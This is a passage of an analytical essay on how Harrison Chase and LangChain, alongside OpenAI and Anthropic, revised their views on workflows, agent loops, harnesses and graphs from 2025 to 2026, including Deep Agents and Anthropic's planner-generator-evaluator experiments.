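OpenAI has since added some of them to the Agents SDK. In December 2025 a contributor, seratch (2025), proposed human approval with saved, resumable state for the Python version, following a similar design in the TypeScript version. The SDK's documentation now lists human involvement, persistent memory and tracing, which records each step for debugging. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a process much like LangGraph's. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses when the model asks to use it, and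 the application can store the state and resume later. LangGraph can pause at any point inside a node, whereas OpenAI's mechanism is tied to tool calls. These additions suggest that Chase was right about what production systems need, but they give developers less reason to choose LangGraph for those features.

### Commercial interests

LangGraph is open source, and LangChain earns its revenue from LangSmith, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*. Investors valued the company at $3 billion in November 2026. Chase's post directs readers to LangSmith for debugging, which he calls crucial for building reliable agents. LangSmith also works with other frameworks or with none, so the company can profit from developers who never use LangGraph. The company also benefits from the belief that reliable agents are hard to build and require special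 tools. OpenAI has an interest too, since its guide promotes its own SDK, which connects to OpenAI's products for testing and training models.

Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, called Chase's argument "remarkably" balanced for someone with "obvious skin in the game", because he left room for both workflows and agents. Latent Space already knew Chase, who had been a guest on the podcast several times. Its description fits most of the post, which criticizes LangChain's early products and admits that some developers need no framework, but it doesn't fit the 10% claim.

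Latent Space also made a better argument for OpenAI's side than OpenAI had. People who work closely with AI labs have seen a new model make hundreds of hours of workflow tuning obsolete overnight. The newsletter pointed to the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Google, which plan and carry out research with very little workflow engineering. It also cited the researcher Hyung Won Chung's observation that adding structure helps in the short term but tends to hurt performance as models scale. If that pattern holds, developers will value being able to remove structure without changing frameworks, but they will have less and less structure for a framework to manage.

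## How Chase's position changed as agents became more reliable (mid-2025 to 2026)

In the same April 2025 post, Chase predicted that tool-calling loops would improve as models got better, and would be enough for some applications. For others, he thought workflows would remain simpler, cheaper and faster, and that most production systems would still combine the two.

Chase added that a simple loop would probably suffice only if the model had been trained on plenty of data from the task itself. The AI labs might do this for common tasks such as coding. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI already used the loop, and OpenAI's Deep Research showed what training for a single job could achieve. But he expected most business tasks to be too specific for this. Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten, for example, each handle customer support differently, and he thought that so far only the large labs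 could train a leading model for a specific task.

Even a small mismatch could matter. Chase cited Ben Hylak's complaint that the newest models had become bad at working in Cursor, a code editor, because the labs were optimizing them for the command line.

The newsletter Latent Space objected that new models make hand-built structure obsolete. It also pointed to Bolt and Manus, which had succeeded with Anthropic's Claude and very little workflow engineering. Both sides expected models to improve, but they disagreed about how far the improvement would carry over to tasks no model had been trained to do. If it carries over widely, Klarna's support desk will need a custom workflow only until the next model or the one after.

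### Simple tasks for agents, complex tasks for code

OpenAI launched Agent Builder on 6 October 2025. The next day, Chase (2025) explained in *Not Another Workflow Builder* why LangChain had never made a visual workflow builder, although users had asked for one from the start.

Chase matched designs to the complexity of the task. For simple tasks, he recommended an agent that a non-programmer sets up by writing instructions and choosing tools. For complex tasks, he recommended workflows written in code, because LangChain had found that pure agents weren't reliable enough. That left visual builders with tasks of medium complexity. Most non-technical people still found these builders hard to use, and beyond a modest size a visual workflow became a mess of boxes and arrows. Chase expected visual builders to be useful for fewer tasks over time, as better models let simple agents do more and models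 that write code made coded workflows easy to write.

In April, Chase had reserved the bare loop for tasks the model had been trained on. Six months later he thought it was becoming good enough for simple tasks in general. OpenAI's later decision to shut down Agent Builder fits his prediction, though companies drop products for many reasons. Chase also had a product to promote when he made that prediction, because LangChain announced a preview of its own no-code agent builder the same month, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026).

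### The loop starts to work

Chase returned to Sequoia Capital's podcast for *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents* (21 January 2026). He said the loop had been the idea behind agents from the start, and that AutoGPT had failed in 2023 because neither the models nor the software around them were good enough. Now, he said, the loop was working. LangChain had noticed this around June or July 2025, when Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus were all taking off with the same basic loop. Many programmers noticed only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Chase wasn't sure whether the models had become good enough early or late in 2025.

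He cited the success of these products as evidence but gave no measured success rates. He also said agents still made too many mistakes to work unchecked and were most useful for first drafts, such as a code change for a programmer to review or a report on why a company's servers had failed. Klarna, one of his April examples of a company with unusual needs, was now an example of a good use of agents. When its automated first response fails, an agent works in the background and writes a report for the employee who takes over, so the agent can be useful without being reliable enough to settle the case.

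Chase also said that task-specific structure, which developers used to put into LangGraph, was "moving into the tools and the instructions". The system was as complex as before, but more of it was written in ordinary language. In the refund example, the 30-day limit could move from a step in the graph to the agent's instructions, where the model might fail to apply it. It could also move into the refund tool, which would reject late requests whatever steps the agent took. A company can therefore give up a fixed order of steps and still enforce some of its rules in code.

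Chase had valued workflows partly because they give developers control over context, which is harder to keep with agents. In January he pointed out that nobody knows what an agent's context will be at step 14, because the 13 steps before it could have pulled in anything. Digital Today reported that on a VentureBeat podcast in March, he described a trend toward letting the model decide what to look at. His answer was to record every step in a trace, so that developers can see what the model received and correct the system. His company sells LangSmith, which records such traces. At a 2026 event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he repeated his view that bad context causes more failures than weak models do. But he now relied more on inspecting context afterward than on prescribing it beforehand.

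*On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* (Chase, February 2026) divides LangChain's software into three generations: the original LangChain package, LangGraph, and Deep Agents, a ready-made agent. Chase wrote that Deep Agents had become practical because models reasoned better, so developers could leave more decisions to them. He recommended each package for different uses, but none for a simple request to a model.

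### What a harness adds

Chase calls Deep Agents a harness, meaning an agent loop that comes with planning, file storage and other defaults. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* (Chase, 2025), he described it as a general-purpose version of Claude Code. LangChain introduced the project with the observation that a plain loop can produce "shallow" agents. Deep Agents adds several things to help with longer tasks:

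- Default instructions and a planning tool encourage the model to organize the work before and during a task.
- A file system gives the agent somewhere to put material that would crowd its context. If a search returns a very long result, the harness can save it to a file, and the model looks up the parts it needs.
- Summarization shortens the conversation. Before calling the model, code checks whether the context has grown too long and, if so, replaces older messages with a summary. The full messages can stay in a file.
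- Subagents take on parts of the job, each with its own context. Only a subagent's final answer goes back to the main agent.

These parts don't automatically work well together. Chase described subagents that did all the work and then answered, in effect, "Look at my work above", but the main agent couldn't see that work. LangChain had to word its instructions so that subagents put their findings in the final answer.

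Developers can change the harness through what LangChain calls middleware, code that runs before the agent starts, before each model call, or around model and tool calls. A harness therefore contains plenty of fixed code, but this code manages the loop in the same way for any task, whereas a workflow's fixed steps are written for a particular task, such as handling refunds.

A harness also has to suit the model. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to edit files differently, so Deep Agents switches editing tools depending on the model. This addresses the kind of mismatch Hylak had noticed in Cursor. Chase expected most companies to use a harness from LangChain or another supplier, because building one is harder than building a framework.

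In April 2025, Chase doubted that ready-made agents would ever be reliable enough. Deep Agents is a clear change from that view, though it runs on LangGraph, as he thought such agents should.

### Anthropic's experiments with structure

Some of the best evidence on whether better models make structure obsolete comes from Anthropic. On 24 March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a system that builds whole applications from a short prompt. A planner agent expanded the prompt into a specification. A generator agent wrote the software one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator agent clicked through the running program and reported faults. The engineer asked both this system and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, for a program that makes video games. The game in the single agent's version didn't respond to the player. The game in the larger system's version did, but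 that system cost more than 20 times as much to run.

The engineer first tried to simplify the system drastically and couldn't match the original results. Removing one part at a time worked better. With the newer Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed sprints and worked coherently for over two hours. It still needed the planner because it attempted too little when given only the short prompt. The evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint. Running it wasted money on tasks the new model handled well alone, but in a music program it found a record button that captured no sound.

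Another piece of structure became obsolete even faster. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context partway through. When they ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, it no longer did this, and the resets were "dead weight".

So structure that makes up for a model's weakness can become obsolete within months, as predicted in the objection to Chase. But the planner stayed in the harness after the same upgrade made the sprints unnecessary. Anthropic's engineer concluded that as models improve, the range of useful harness designs shifts but doesn't shrink. The evidence comes from a few runs that the company judged itself, and it doesn't apply to structure with other purposes, such as a rule that an employee must approve large payments.

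In May 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code a way to create its own structure for a task. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents. The programmer Jarred Sumner used such scripts to translate Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, into Rust. The job took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests.

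Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) says these scripts help with three weaknesses of a single long loop. Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own findings when it checks them. It also gradually loses track of the original instructions, especially after the harness summarizes the conversation.

Under Anthropic's 2024 definitions, a script that a model writes for a single job is still a workflow once it starts, because code fixes the path. Anthropic's documentation now distinguishes designs by whether the plan is in the script or Claude decides it turn by turn. Several of the recommended patterns are the 2024 patterns with agents in place of single LLM calls, much as Chase had suggested in April 2025. In October 2025, he also named getting AI to write better workflows as a problem worth solving.

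Anthropic still warns that the scripts cost more and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need them. The March account repeats the 2024 advice to find the simplest solution. Anthropic's view of when to add structure therefore hasn't changed, but it now lets the model write more of that structure.

### Graphs after the loop started working

In July 2026, developers began talking about "graph engineering". The term started as a joke, according to Bouchard's *Graph Engineering, Without the Hype*. On 22 July, Sydney Runkle and Chase used the discussion to explain when they would still choose a graph, in a LangChain blog post titled *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*.

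Runkle and Chase recommended graphs for work with a predictable structure, such as a compliance process that requires approval before the system does anything outside the company. Another example is a system that answers questions from a company's internal knowledge. It always classifies the question, searches and then writes the answer, but three agents do the searching, one each for GitHub, Notion documents and Slack messages. Runkle and Chase wrote that such a design makes the system cheaper, faster and more predictable, but they gave no figures.

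Deep research was their example of when not to use a graph, because a researcher can't know in advance which sources will matter or what questions they will raise. LangChain wrote its early research system as a fixed workflow and later replaced it with a more agentic loop. GPT-Researcher did the same, and now uses Deep Agents. In 2023, Chase had cited GPT-Researcher as useful because it always followed the same steps, so its switch is good evidence for the view that models need less structure as they improve.

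Anthropic chose differently for the research command built into Claude Code. Its script always searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources and removes claims that fail the check. The two designs have a lot in common because agents still do the searching and checking, but in Anthropic's design a model doesn't decide whether to cross-check.

Runkle and Chase also rejected the idea that loops had replaced graphs, because a loop is itself a simple graph. They are right, but a tool-calling loop has the same graph whether the agent handles refunds or research, so developers still have to decide whether to lay out the steps of a particular task. For deep research, LangChain decided that they shouldn't. Runkle and Chase reported more than 65 million LangGraph downloads a month, but that figure probably includes many people who never design a graph, because LangChain's plain loop and Deep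 Agents both run on LangGraph.

Their main example of a mixed system is an agent that maintains documentation. Someone asks for a change in Slack, and the system produces a pull request, a proposed change to files that a person can review before accepting. The steps fall into three groups.

| Kind of step | Steps in the documentation agent | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Operations in Slack and in Linear, which tracks tasks | Nothing |
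| Single model call | Classifying the request; synthesizing the results | The content of one output, without using tools |
| Full agent | Writing reference documentation; writing conceptual documentation | Which steps to take within the relevant codebase |

Posting to Slack works the same way every time, so a model could only add cost and mistakes. Classifying a request takes some judgment, but one model call is enough. Writing the documentation requires finding the right files and understanding what the code does, which varies too much between requests to script. Runkle and Chase said the mixture made the system predictable, powerful and efficient, but they didn't compare it with a single agent on the same requests.

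In their account, agents had now become reliable enough for a node to contain a whole agent. In April 2025, Chase had already recommended putting agents inside workflows, so his confidence in agents had changed more than the design had.

### How the forecast has held up

Chase's condition about training now looks too strict. Coding and research agents took off first, which fits the condition, but agents also became useful for investigating server failures and preparing financial research. Good instructions and tools supplied some of the knowledge that he had expected to require training. At the 2026 Sequoia event he restated the condition as a matter of degree, saying that an off-the-shelf harness works better the closer a task is to what the model's developers trained it on, and that companies should customize the harness more for tasks further from that training.

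He also recommended starting with a general harness and adding checks as the purpose becomes narrower, which nearly reverses the order in Anthropic's 2024 guide. A ready-made harness makes this approach more practical because it is quick to set up, even if each run costs more than a workflow would.

His forecast that most production systems would keep combining workflows and agents is harder to check, because the best surveys of deployed systems date from 2025. But the reasons for combining them have changed. Chase said that many of LangChain's customers in financial services found Deep Agents "way too scary" and wanted custom designs they could control. A more capable model won't necessarily satisfy them, because they want to know in advance what the system will do. Chase cited this need in 2024 as a reason to doubt that bare loops would take over, and so far that reason has held up better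 than his doubts about the models.

LangChain has continued to invest in agents since then. In August 2026 it launched Managed Deep Agents, a service that runs the infrastructure for agents, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. In November it raised $300 million, which it plans to spend on LangSmith. Chase said at the time that "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control" (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*).
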